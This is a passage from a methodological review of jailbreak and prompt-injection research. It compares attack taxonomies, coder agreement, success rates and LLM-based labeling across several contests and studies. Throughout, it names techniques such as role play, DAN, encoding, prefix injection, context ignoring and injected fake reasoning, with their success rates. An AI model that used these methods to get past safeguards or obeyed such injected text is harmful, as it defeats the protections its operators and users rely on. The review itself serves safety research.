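| Possible worlds: imagines a setting with different rules | Emulations; world building | 3 |
| Fictionalizing: uses familiar genres, stories or characters | Switching genres; re-storying; roleplaying | 7 |
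| Stratagems: exploits knowledge of how models work | Scattershot; meta-prompting | 5 |

The taxonomy has 12 strategies and 35 techniques, although one technique, the use of stop sequences (markers that signal the end of a text), appears under two strategies. Some categories differ only slightly. For example, possible worlds and fictionalizing both involve invented situations, but in possible worlds the attacker imagines new rules for the world, while in fictionalizing the attacker borrows an existing genre or character.

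### What the study offers in place of an agreement statistic

Inie and colleagues report no kappa, and they could not have calculated one because no interview has two independent sets of labels. They coded five interviews jointly, and a single person coded each of the other 23. This is a reasonable choice for a study meant to discover what people do, but the study does not show whether other researchers would sort the same statements the same way.

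Inie and colleagues argue for the completeness of their categories mainly on the basis of saturation, meaning that further interviews added little to them. But participants recommended one another and borrowed ideas freely, and one said the active group on Twitter was at most about a dozen people. Interviews in such a small community may stop yielding new techniques even if people elsewhere use others. Inie and colleagues do not claim to have listed every possible technique, and they expected many of those they found to become outdated.

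They also decline to count how many participants used each technique, arguing that an approach matters even if only one person uses it. That makes sense for a list of possible attacks, but it means the study cannot show which techniques are most common.

As further support, Inie and colleagues say that most categories in later taxonomies overlap with theirs. They posted the first version of their study in November 2023, the same month as the HackAPrompt paper. The two schemes share several ideas, including encoding and role-play, which is mild evidence that the ideas are useful. But the categories often match only loosely, even when they share a name. Schulhoff and colleagues use "goal hijacking" for an attacker's aim of getting a model to print a target phrase, while the interview study uses it for a technique for redirecting a story.

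### The attacker's intention or the visible text

Schulhoff and colleagues mostly label what a prompt contains, while Inie and colleagues label what attackers say they are doing. What attackers say they are doing is separate from the hazard, because an attacker has a reason for choosing a technique as well as a harm in mind.

Several HackAPrompt contestants used Chinese to make their instructions clearer to the model, but the competition's hierarchy lists translation under obfuscation, which it defines as an attempt to hide words. The ninth challenge inserted a backslash before every character, which broke English words into separate letters and made them hard for ChatGPT to follow. A single Chinese character can carry a whole word or part of one, so the model could still understand it. Chinese may also have helped some contestants avoid the challenge's banned letters. A coder who saw only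 the Chinese text could not tell that the contestants had used it for clarity.

One of Inie and colleagues' participants used translation for a third purpose, giving the model a translation task to distract it from the content. Requests that involve another language can therefore be attempts to hide, clarify or distract. A developer who assumes they are all obfuscation might add a filter that translates inputs before checking them, which may not help against distraction.

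Some techniques in the interview study don't appear in the prompt. Attackers can ask for a new response to the same prompt, start a fresh conversation or raise the model's temperature, which makes its output more random. Others are visible but look like ordinary writing. An outside coder would see only good grammar in the formal, carefully punctuated prompts that one participant wrote because he believed they worked better.

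Labels based on text are easier to check, because researchers can measure agreement between independent coders, or remove the labeled feature and see whether the prompt still works, as in Feng and colleagues' case study. Neither check requires finding the author, and the text is usually all that researchers have for forum prompts. But these checks cannot show that the author used the feature for the reason the label implies.

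Labels based on intention need evidence from attackers. Researchers can ask attackers to explain a prompt, watch them revise it after a failure, or show them the finished categories and ask whether these describe what they did. Inie and colleagues watched demonstrations and checked their descriptions against the interviews, but they do not report asking participants to review the finished taxonomy. The top three HackAPrompt teams also gave reasons for some of their choices in written accounts of their methods.

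Attackers' explanations have limits too. Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed relied on intuition, and one compared the activity to "hacking at something with a machete". Such attackers may have no clear reason for a particular wording, or may think of one only when an interviewer asks. The HackAPrompt team that generated prompts automatically had an overall plan but no separate intention for each prompt.

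Neither project compared attackers' stated purposes with labels based only on the text of their prompts. A competition could do this by asking contestants to record the purpose of each prompt as they submit it, then having independent coders label the same prompts without seeing the answers. If the coders usually inferred the purpose correctly, text labels would be a good substitute for asking the attackers.

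### Later competitions with labels from models

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which 839 participants wrote emails meant to make an AI assistant send an unauthorized message. The contest produced 208,095 distinct prompts. A language model classified about 130,000 of them as direct instruction, obfuscation or social engineering (attacks that resemble a legitimate email). Abdelnabi and colleagues reviewed 200 of the model's annotations and judged 198 correct.

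This is a strong result for three broad categories, but the reviewers seem to have checked the model's answers instead of labeling the emails independently, which makes agreement easier to reach. In both errors, the model missed an attack because the attempt was so indirect. The reviewers knew the emails came from a contest, which made the intention easier to recognize.

In a later revision, Abdelnabi and colleagues added a finer list of techniques. They had GPT-5.4 go through successful attacks in batches of ten and update the list after each batch, ending with 12 families. They then used the list to generate 500 new attacks, of which 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. The list is therefore useful for producing attacks, but the experiment did not test whether coders can reliably sort prompts into the families.

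Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used models for nearly every step of their classification. In their contest, 464 participants hid instructions in material that AI agents would read, such as emails and web pages. One model tagged the attacks with up to eight strategies each, and an algorithm grouped more than 150,000 tags into nearly 1,000 clusters. Models summarized the clusters and shortened the list, which the researchers then inspected and reduced to 27 strategies. They assigned these strategies to all 271,588 attempts, an average of four each. Their account of the process includes no comparison with human labels.

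The most successful strategy, inserting text that imitates the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts. The next two worked in 4.1% and 4.0%, differences small enough to be chance. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that one participant may have used the same strategy many times, and they did not correct for this. They found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and in four of these groups a single person had written every attack. A strategy's success rate may therefore partly reflect the skill of the few people who favored it.

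People can still do the labeling when a contest is small. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 students attacked a model in a university challenge, and the researchers annotated the conversations by hand.

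## The Sapienza challenge: fifty strategies applied to multi-turn dialogues

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome ran the student challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails*. They released the study in October 2025 and a revised version in July 2026. Their taxonomy, which they applied to 1,364 conversations, has about fifty techniques, compared with ten patterns in each of the two schemes for forum prompts.

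### Seven families assembled from earlier schemes

Giarrusso and colleagues gathered techniques from earlier taxonomies rather than trying to describe new attacks. They gave each set of overlapping techniques a single name and refined the result after reading the attacks from their own challenge. They then sorted the techniques into seven families by the main way each one gets past a model's safeguards.

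| Family | What the attacker does | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or a fictional or harmless-looking setting for the request | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is in a special mode or free of its restrictions | 3 |
| Persuasion | Uses arguments, authority, emotion, urgency or threats, as one might with a person | 6 |
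| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model with extra tasks, puzzles or very long text | 4 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes how the request is written so that safeguards do not recognize it | 6 |
| Goal conflict | Gives the model instructions that compete with its safety rules | 6 |
| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with false premises, bad examples or small steps towards a harmful request | 3 |

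"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with the data used to train a model. Here it refers only to the conversation.

The table's 31 techniques form the second level of the hierarchy. The extended version of the study gives a total of 50, which the published version omits. The text and appendix name 16 more variants at the third level, and adding three kinds of virtual AI taken from Yu and colleagues would bring the total to 50. Some of the 50 are therefore subtypes of others. For example, a prompt that casts the model as an unfiltered AI belongs to both "virtual AI" and its parent, "role play".

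### Where the cross-references work

Giarrusso and colleagues name the corresponding earlier category for many families and techniques, which should let readers compare results across studies that use different names. Some of these matches are sound, but others pair categories that differ.

| New category | Earlier category | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | Yu and colleagues' defined personas and virtual AIs | Closely; the new scheme puts them back under one heading |
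| Benign context framing | Yu and colleagues' disguised intent | Closely |
| Cognitive overload | "Attention shifting", credited to Yu and colleagues | Partly; the group comes from Liu and colleagues |
| Encoding and obfuscation | "Character-level encoding", credited to Liu and colleagues | Not at all; none of their ten patterns covers encoding |
| Context saturation | Context Overflow from HackAPrompt | Same method, different purpose |

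HackAPrompt contestants padded their prompts to cut the model's response short. In the new scheme, the padding is supposed to overwhelm the model so that it fails to block a harmful request. Combining results for the two categories would mix attacks that work for different reasons.

Liu and colleagues treated "assumed responsibility" as a kind of pretending. The new scheme also changes this, without a cross-reference, by putting an "assumption of responsibility" technique in the goal-conflict family. The technique covers prompts that urge the model to use its own judgment instead of following rules. Later researchers had already applied the original label very differently, so the move makes old and new counts even harder to compare.

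The consolidation compressed some sources considerably. For the persuasion family, Giarrusso and colleagues started from the forty techniques that Zeng and colleagues had described in thirteen groups, and kept only those they considered most relevant to jailbreaks. They also added instruction repetition, which comes from Rao and colleagues.

The families are not all based on the same criterion. Giarrusso and colleagues equate goal conflict with competing objectives, one of the two weaknesses that explain why handwritten attacks work. But role-play can exploit the same weakness, so this definition does not separate goal conflict from impersonation. Damianakis and Psounis, who compared 44 earlier schemes with their own, left competing objectives out of their taxonomy because it describes why an attack works rather than how it is written.

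### Nine tasks against one model

The participants were 48 students on a master's course in AI and robotics, and each had a two-hour session. Their target was Minerva-7B-instruct-v1.0, a small model that Sapienza researchers had trained on Italian and English. Giarrusso and colleagues divided the students into groups and assigned them tasks from three areas:

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Data | Elicit gender bias; elicit ethnic bias; violate someone's privacy |
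| Model | Obtain information that could cause physical harm; obtain information that could cause other harm; make the model state falsehoods |
| Infrastructure | Break an arbitrary restriction; reveal a hidden word; extract part of the system prompt |

For the infrastructure tasks, the researchers wrote the restrictions and the hidden word into the system prompt. Attacks on such rules are prompt injections by Damianakis and Psounis's definition. When the researchers later removed infrastructure attacks, 91 of the 185 successful conversations remained, so about half of the successes broke rules invented for the challenge.

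The students wrote mostly in Italian. Their conversations averaged about three messages from the attacker, and some had only one. Giarrusso and colleagues call the 1,364 items, about 28 per student, "unique branches" of conversations, which suggests that a student could return to an earlier point and try a different message. Branches from the same conversation would share an opening, so they would not be independent cases.

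In *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine*, Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024) wrote a dataset of Italian questions and answers to test prompts that contain many examples of unsafe answers. According to Giarrusso and colleagues, that dataset has only single-message attacks, labelled by harm but not by technique. They believe theirs is the first Italian dataset with both multi-turn attacks and technique labels.

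### How the researchers labeled the dialogues

Giarrusso and colleagues say they annotated the conversations manually and designed the labels to capture combinations of techniques. Most conversations received several labels. The researchers do not say how many people did the coding, whether anyone coded a conversation twice, or how the coders settled disagreements. They report no kappa, percent agreement or other measure of reliability.

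It also does not explain who decided whether an attack had succeeded. Success can be hard to judge for a task such as eliciting gender bias. Rao and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on whether attacks had succeeded, even though the attacks they judged had clearer aims.

Coders may disagree because some of the categories overlap. Giarrusso and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model to complete a text overlaps with both goal conflict and cognitive overload. They define "fictional framing" as including jokes, but their appendix lists joking pretexts under "benign context framing". In one of their examples of benign context framing, the user claims government authorization, which another coder could reasonably label an appeal to authority.

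Giarrusso and colleagues call the taxonomy "empirically validated", but they applied it to the same attacks they had used to refine it.

Another dataset, MHJ, contains 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. Giarrusso and colleagues note that its labels drew on the attackers' own accounts of their strategy. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) lists the dataset's seven tactics, which include obfuscation, request framing and hidden intention.

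Each label in the Italian dataset applies to a whole conversation. Suppose a student tries the retired swindler's persona, gets a refusal, and succeeds two messages later with an encoding. Both techniques get credit, although the persona may have contributed nothing. Labeling each turn separately, as Damianakis and Psounis do, avoids this problem but can miss a gradual escalation, so a dataset of multi-turn attacks probably needs both kinds of label.

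### Which families were common and which succeeded

The attacks succeeded in 13.6% of conversations overall. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one conversation can belong to several families.

| Category | Dialogues | Share of 1,364 | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 51.0% | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 45.7% | 74 | 11.9% |
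| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 14.5% | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11 | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 3.7% | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 7 | 6.4% |

The last two rows are separate from the families. "Automatic attacks" covers conversations that relied mainly on trigger texts that other researchers' algorithms had already found, and "No technique" covers plain requests.

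Impersonation was the most common family, as in the forum collections, though its share was smaller. The figures include some reused forum prompts, since students used DAN in 22 conversations. Of the 48 students, 36 used benign context framing on its own in at least one conversation, so its use was not limited to a few enthusiasts.

The success rates differ less than the ranking makes them appear. The widest gap is between the data poisoning family (95% confidence interval about 13% to 23%) and the encoding family (about 6% to 15%). Taken alone, this gap would barely pass the usual test of statistical significance, but it is the largest of 21 possible comparisons and the branches are not independent.

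The mix of tasks also affects the rates. Students succeeded in 48% of attempts to break an arbitrary restriction, far above the overall rate, so a family they used often on that task would look more effective. The results also may not carry over to stronger models, because a small model that cannot decode an encoded request will not answer it, however weak its safeguards are.

### How labeling errors change success rates

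A category's success rate depends on the labels in both the numerator and the denominator. If the coders had overlooked an encoding in just five successful dialogues, the encoding family's corrected rate would be 18 out of 144, or 12.5%, which would move it from last to fifth among the seven families. Labeling errors unrelated to the outcome mostly make families look more alike. Errors linked to the outcome are worse, and they could easily arise here if coders looked harder for a technique when they could see that an attack had worked.

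The boundary between encoding and automatic attacks matters even more. The encoding family includes "lexical techniques", short trigger phrases that may come from people or algorithms, but Giarrusso and colleagues classified an attack as automatic if it relied mainly on a trigger that an algorithm had found. Students used lexical techniques alone in 41 dialogues and succeeded in 12. If the family's total includes those dialogues, the rest of the family succeeded once in 98 attempts. A coder who classified the 12 lexical successes as automatic would report a success rate for encoding of about 1% instead of 9%.

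The project's website reports 1,398 conversations and 195 successes, slightly more than the paper does. The difference shows how much the published rates can vary.

| Family | Paper | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 14.4% | 17.1% |
| Data poisoning | 17.2% | 16.9% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 15.1% | 14.3% |
| Goal conflict | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 9.4% | 7.8% |

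Persuasion is the most successful family on the website but only the third most successful in the paper. The extra conversations cannot explain all the changes, so some labels or verdicts on success must also differ between the two sets. If the website only added 34 conversations to the paper's set, 24 of them were failures. Even if all 24 were labelled as impersonation, that family's success rate would fall only to 14.6%, which is still above the website's 14.3%.

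### Detecting jailbreaks with GPT-5

Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether their taxonomy could help GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, recognize jailbreaks. They removed the infrastructure attacks, because they considered judging a user's intent in those too subjective, and used the 91 successful dialogues that remained.

In the detection test, GPT-5 read only the user's messages and had to either name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign". The researchers ran the test with and without the taxonomy in the instructions.

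| | Detected without taxonomy | Missed without taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected with taxonomy | 58 | 13 |
| Missed with taxonomy | 2 | 18 |

The detection rate rose from 65.9% (60 of 91) to 78.0% (71 of 91). The two versions disagreed on 15 dialogues, and the taxonomy helped on 13 of them. If the dialogues were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 4 to 20 percentage points.

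However, every dialogue in the test was a jailbreak, so a detector that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%. Giving GPT-5 a long list of attacks may simply have made it more likely to label any dialogue a jailbreak. The test cannot show whether it would also have flagged harmless conversations more often.

Giarrusso and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks. That may be right for a single conversation, but most users are not attacking the model. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are jailbreaks, a gain of 12 percentage points catches 12 more jailbreaks. If the taxonomy also raised the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, it would block 99 more harmless conversations.

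Later studies of multi-turn detection include harmless dialogues for this reason. *Conf-Guard* (2026) uses them to measure how many ordinary conversations a detector lets through. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) tests detectors on 8,182 safe conversations and 5,856 jailbreaks. Some of the safe conversations are about sensitive subjects, which makes them a harder test than small talk.

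The taxonomy may also have shown GPT-5 what the researchers counted as a jailbreak. The largest gain, 29.4%, was on attempts to make the model state falsehoods. A request for help with an article based on a false claim may not look like an attack unless the taxonomy lists planting false facts as a technique. The researchers had refined the taxonomy using the same challenge, so it may fit these dialogues better than new ones.

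With the taxonomy, GPT-5 flagged more of the attacks that had worked on Minerva, but whether it became better at telling attacks from ordinary conversations remains untested.

### Naming the technique

In the second test, GPT-5 read both sides of each conversation except the model's final response and had to identify the techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues measured recall, the share of their own labels that GPT-5 found.

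| Level of the taxonomy | Recall without taxonomy | Recall with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Technique | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Variant | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Recall improved at every level but stayed low. Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 missed about three quarters of the families and four fifths of the techniques. The study gives no confidence intervals. It also doesn't report precision, so readers cannot tell how many of the techniques GPT-5 named were wrong.

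The comparison also gave the taxonomy an advantage. Without it, GPT-5 answered in its own words, and the researchers matched those words to the closest categories. Any poor match would lower the score without the taxonomy, so at least some of the small gain could come from giving GPT-5 the right vocabulary.

GPT-5 may have scored low for reasons other than misunderstanding the attacks. Its instructions asked for techniques likely to make the model comply in its next response, whereas the human labels covered all the techniques in a conversation. If GPT-5 listed only the decisive technique, it would lose points for leaving out the rest. The human labels may also contain errors.

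Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did much better with a different taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis gave it definitions, boundary rules and examples for 34 techniques, and it found 94% of the technique labels that one of the two researchers had assigned to 300 prompt injections. The injections were single texts rather than conversations, and the human coder had helped to write the rules. Still, the result suggests that GPT-5's recall of 0.20 is weak evidence of what current models can do with a detailed codebook.

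### Fifty categories for 1,364 dialogues

With one label per dialogue, spread evenly, each of the fifty techniques would have about 27 examples. Multiple labels raise that average, but the spread is very uneven. Among combined attacks, role play appeared 331 times, context ignoring (telling the model to disregard earlier instructions) 244 times and benign context framing 240 times. Far fewer dialogues show what a technique does by itself. Benign context framing was used alone most often, in 51 dialogues.

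Researchers would normally want about 200 independent dialogues for each technique to distinguish a true success rate of 10% from one of 20%. Three of the seven families, containing 12 of the 31 second-level techniques, have fewer than 200 dialogues in total. The extended version breaks down success by both technique and task, which spreads only 185 successful dialogues across 450 combinations of fifty techniques and nine tasks.

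Some of the study's more specific claims depend on very few cases. After excluding the arbitrary-restriction task, Giarrusso and colleagues call DAN the most effective combination of techniques, with seven successes in 22 dialogues (31.8%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 53%. Another combination succeeded in six of 20 dialogues (30%), so one more success would have put it ahead.

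Reliability is also harder to establish with more categories. Krippendorff recommends at least five chance agreements per category. Even if two people coded all 1,364 dialogues, a technique would have to appear in about 83 of them to meet that standard.

More detailed categories also give coders more ways to disagree. Damianakis and Psounis measured this by comparing the model's labels with the human's at two levels of detail.

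| Measure | 6 classes | 34 techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping labels | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Texts with exactly the same set of labels | 87% | 56% |

The coders, the texts and the codebook were the same at both levels, so the drop in agreement comes from the extra detail. Only the first alpha counts as good by Krippendorff's convention. These figures measure agreement between a model and one person, and two people might agree more or less often. But a similar drop seems likely for the Italian dialogues, which have more categories and no published boundary rules.

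Researchers can merge small categories to get more examples in each, but the merged categories can mix different kinds of harm. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, a 2026 study, dropped two harm categories, with 18 and 26 attacks, because they were too small for stable results. It merged five others into larger neighbors, which put self-harm under hate speech.

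The hierarchy in *Guarding the Guardrails* offers a more principled way to merge, since the researchers can report results by family and keep the technique labels for closer study. Family averages can hide important differences, though. Prefix injection, which supplies opening words for the model to continue from, succeeded in 31.1% of the combined attacks that used it (19 out of about 61). The average for its family, goal conflict, was 11.9%. Even with so few cases, the gap is wide enough to deserve a follow-up, and a scheme with only seven categories would have missed it.

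Giarrusso and colleagues plan a second challenge with longer dialogues and more automated attacks. Longer dialogues would show more of how an attack develops, but each would also have more labels, making it harder to credit a success to any one technique. For comparing techniques, it would help more if many students tried the same technique on the same task and two people coded the results separately.

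## Six language models as coders, checked by two experts

The 1,364 dialogues in *Guarding the Guardrails* were few enough for researchers to label by hand. For *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) wanted to label 114,000 prompts, so they had six language models vote on the categories and asked two experts to check a sample. They concluded that a unanimous vote can replace expert judgment, but they published no figures that test this conclusion.

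### A vote on the type of attack

Hossain and colleagues started with 125 plain harmful requests from an existing benchmark. They defined 13 types of cyber-attack plus an "Other" category. Each model received the full list of categories with a few worked examples and independently assigned one category to each request. The category with the most votes became the label. Hossain and colleagues then combined every request with 912 sets of jailbreak tactics. Each resulting prompt kept its request's label, so 125 rounds of voting determined all 114,000 labels.

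The categories describe the kind of harm requested, so they belong to the hazard dimension. Some names could mislead a reader who knows the technique taxonomies. "Social engineering" here means that the user wants help manipulating another person, whereas Damianakis and Psounis use the term for prompts that manipulate the model. The correct label for the invented example of the retired swindler would be phishing, whatever persona or encoding the user chose.

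A fine-tuned model labeled the jailbreak tactics in a separate step, following the extraction instructions from *WildTeaming at Scale*. Hossain and colleagues report no human check of these labels, so their finding that role-play and "contextualization" are the leading tactics for every type of attack is unverified. For the same reason, the experts' audit is not evidence that models can recognize tactics.

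The six voters were small open models, far weaker than the best models of 2026. Five had seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the sixth, a version of Google's Gemma 3, had 270 million. The published counts imply that Gemma chose the winning category on about 54% of prompts, while the model that chose it most often did so on about 85%, yet every vote had equal weight. The winning category sometimes had only one vote, so "majority vote" is a loose description, and Hossain and colleagues do not explain how they broke ties.

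### How far the models agreed

For each category, the table gives the number of requests, calculated from the published totals, and the models' Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more coders.

| Category | What the request seeks | Requests | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Viruses, ransomware and other malicious software | 71 | 0.37 |
| Social engineering | Manipulation of people | 11 | 0.60 |
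| Phishing | Deception to obtain passwords or personal data | 6 | 0.68 |
| Keylogging | Recording what someone types | 5 | 0.80 |
| Remote code execution | Running code on someone else's machine | 5 | 0.65 |
| Denial of service | Overloading a system so that others cannot use it | 4 | 0.75 |
| Data exfiltration | Copying data out without permission | 3 | 0.58 |
| Exploit kit delivery | Code that finds and attacks a device's weaknesses | 3 | 0.48 |
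| USB-based attack | An attack through a USB device | 2 | 0.65 |
| Backdoor implantation | A hidden way into a system | 1 | 0.80 |
| Password cracking | Working out passwords | 1 | 0.80 |
| Privilege escalation | More access than an account should have | 1 | 0.60 |

The remaining 12 requests went to "Other", for which the study gives no kappa, and none went to the last category, fileless attacks.

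Hossain and colleagues report an overall kappa of only 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.097). This cannot come from the same calculation as the category kappas. In the standard method, the overall kappa is a weighted average of the category kappas, so it could not be near zero when the lowest category kappa is 0.37. The "Other" category is too small to explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is that the overall figure measures something else. Hossain and colleagues say they recorded only whether each model agreed with the winning label. If five of the six models chose the winning category on every request, agreement would be good, but a kappa calculated this way would be −0.20 because the dissenting votes would be spread evenly across the requests. Weighting the category kappas by category size gives an overall value of roughly 0.5, so the models' agreement was probably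 moderate rather than negligible.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that models reach near-perfect agreement on narrow technical categories, but for several of these categories the evidence is a single request. If five of six models assign a category to one request and no model uses it for anything else, the kappa for that category is about 0.80, and with four of six it is about 0.60. These are the values for password cracking and privilege escalation, which had one request each.

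The low value for malware probably has more to do with the scheme, whose categories overlap. A keylogger is a kind of malware, and an attacker can deliver it on a USB stick. Phishing is likewise a form of social engineering. Each request gets only one label, so a model often has to choose between two defensible answers, and Hossain and colleagues describe no rule for choosing the more specific one.

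### What the two experts found

For the audit, Hossain and colleagues drew a stratified sample of 300 prompts. The winning category had five or six votes for half of them and three votes for the other half. They included no prompts whose winning category had four votes.

| Category | Experts agreed with each other | Vote matched expert 1 | Vote matched expert 2 | Vote matched the label both experts chose |
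|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6% | 54.2% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| USB-based attack | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exploit kit delivery | 87% | 31% | 31% | 36% |
| Denial of service | 80% | 71% | 69% | 86% |
| Malware | 56% | 51% | 87% | 88% |
| Remote code execution | 36% | 27% | 50% | 25% |
| Social engineering | 30% | 18% | 20% | 38% |

In the six categories not shown, the vote matched every label on which the experts agreed.

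The 71.1% covers all prompts on which the two experts chose the same category, regardless of how many models voted for the winning category. For example, the percentages for denial of service are consistent with 45 prompts, of which the experts agreed on 36 and the models' vote matched theirs on 31. Hossain and colleagues call the prompts on which the experts agreed the "high-confidence subset", but they also use "high-confidence" for the half of the sample with five or six votes, so a reader could easily mistake 71.1% for the accuracy of strong votes. They report no separate results for strong, weak or unanimous votes.

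Agreement rises from 54.2% and 64.8% to 71.1% because the prompts that divided the experts are left out. The overall figures imply that, on those prompts, the vote matched the first expert about 9% of the time, the second about 48%, and neither about 42%. Across the whole audit, the vote matched both experts on just over half the prompts. The experts agreed with each other more often than the vote agreed with either of them.

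The sample also has problems. The percentages in nine category rows are possible only if those rows together contain at least 322 prompts, more than the stated sample of 300. Many of the prompts must also be versions of the same requests. If the rows follow the models' labels, as the sampling suggests, at least 36 USB prompts came from two requests, and at least 21 password-cracking prompts came from one. The vote's complete failure on USB attacks may therefore reflect two mistaken labels. Without that row, the overall match with the experts' shared labels would rise from 71.1% to about 80% to 85%.

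Hossain and colleagues do not say whether the experts read the plain requests, as the models did, or the finished jailbreak prompts. If they read the finished prompts, some of the disagreement may come from the experts and models judging different texts.

### Models that make the same mistakes

If six models each mislabeled 30% of requests and their errors were independent, all six would be wrong on fewer than one request in a thousand, so unanimity would be excellent evidence that a label was right. If the models always erred on the same requests, all six would be wrong on 30% of them, and their agreement would be no stronger evidence than a single model's answer.

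The six models were not very independent. Two share the Llama 3.1 base model and two were made by Mistral. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data may give models correlated biases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on a public benchmark, two models with a shared base gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing the six models with more accurate ones would reduce mistakes but might not make their agreement more informative.

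Voting does not solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that models from different providers made the same confident errors more often than chance would explain.

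These tests used questions with known answers. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) covers a task closer to jailbreak coding, applying a codebook to conversations. Three models from different companies read 100 extracts from mathematics lessons and classified the reason for each student's mistake. Two researchers labeled the same extracts separately, agreeing with a kappa of 0.588, then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' answers.

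| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Between pairs of models | 0.755–0.781 |
| Each model and the researchers' final labels | 0.524–0.597 |
| Majority vote of the models and the final labels | 0.568 |

The first row alone makes the labels look better than they are. The models all tended to diagnose a "conceptual gap", which was their most common wrong answer for every other category. They also used "not applicable" for 9% to 10% of extracts, while the researchers used it for 21%. In one case, the recording cut off before the student finished, yet all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

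The jailbreak vote may have a similar bias towards malware, which received 71 of the 125 labels. The benchmark may contain many malware requests, but malware is also the broadest category on the list, and models may choose it when unsure. Checking a random sample of requests labeled "malware" against a wider choice of labels would help settle the question.

### Easy prompts and ambiguous ones

Experts tend to agree on clear cases, which are also easier for models. To measure the difference between clear and ambiguous cases, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students apply the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*). They compared each model with one student at a time and used the other two students only to sort the texts into clear and ambiguous.

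| Type of study | Agreement with the third student when the other two agreed | When they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher agreement among the students | about 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Lower agreement among the students | about 0.81 | 0.65 |

Each decision had only two possible answers, so the figures can't be compared with those for 14 types of cyber-attack. But the drop of 16 to 23 percentage points shows why accuracy on prompts that experts agree about should not be assumed to hold for a whole collection. Mistral 7B, one of the six voters in the jailbreak study, had the lowest agreement with the students among the 13 models.

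Nakamura and colleagues also argue against treating the human labels as correct. Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the students (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, another of the six jailbreak voters, got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them.

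This argument applies to part of the jailbreak audit. The experts agreed on only 30% of the social engineering prompts and 36% of the remote code execution prompts, so the definitions are probably at fault and the experts' labels are a poor standard for judging the models' vote. The argument does not explain the results for exploit kits and USB attacks, where the experts usually agreed and the models' vote differed from their labels. The models may have misread the requests, or the experts may have shared an interpretation that the written definitions did not convey.

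Disagreement among models can still be useful. In the political science studies, the models disagreed much more on texts that the students also disagreed on, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend using split votes to choose which texts people should review. That seems a sensible use of the six-model vote, but it would not catch errors that all the models share, so people should also review some of the unanimous labels.

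### Why the audit needs reweighting

A stratified sample is a good way to study weak votes, which might be too rare in a random sample. But the pooled result describes the full collection only if the groups have the same proportions in the sample as in the collection. Suppose the vote is right on 80% of prompts with five or six votes and on 45% of those with three, and strong votes make up 70% of the collection.

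| | Accuracy | Share of audit | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or six votes | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Three votes | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | | 62.5% | 69.5% |

Overall accuracy is the sum of each group's accuracy multiplied by its share. This gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 45% = 62.5% for the audit and 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 45% = 69.5% for the collection, although the models' answers are the same in both calculations. If strong votes made up only 30% of the collection, its overall accuracy would be 55.5%, so the audit's pooled figure can be too low or too high.

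Reweighting cannot correct for a group that nobody sampled. If 60% of prompts had five or six votes, 20% had four and 20% had three, the two audited groups would contribute 57 percentage points to the overall accuracy. That accuracy could then be anywhere from 57% to 77%, depending on the unsampled four-vote group. It would probably lie between 66% and 73%, since four votes should be more reliable than three and less reliable than five or six.

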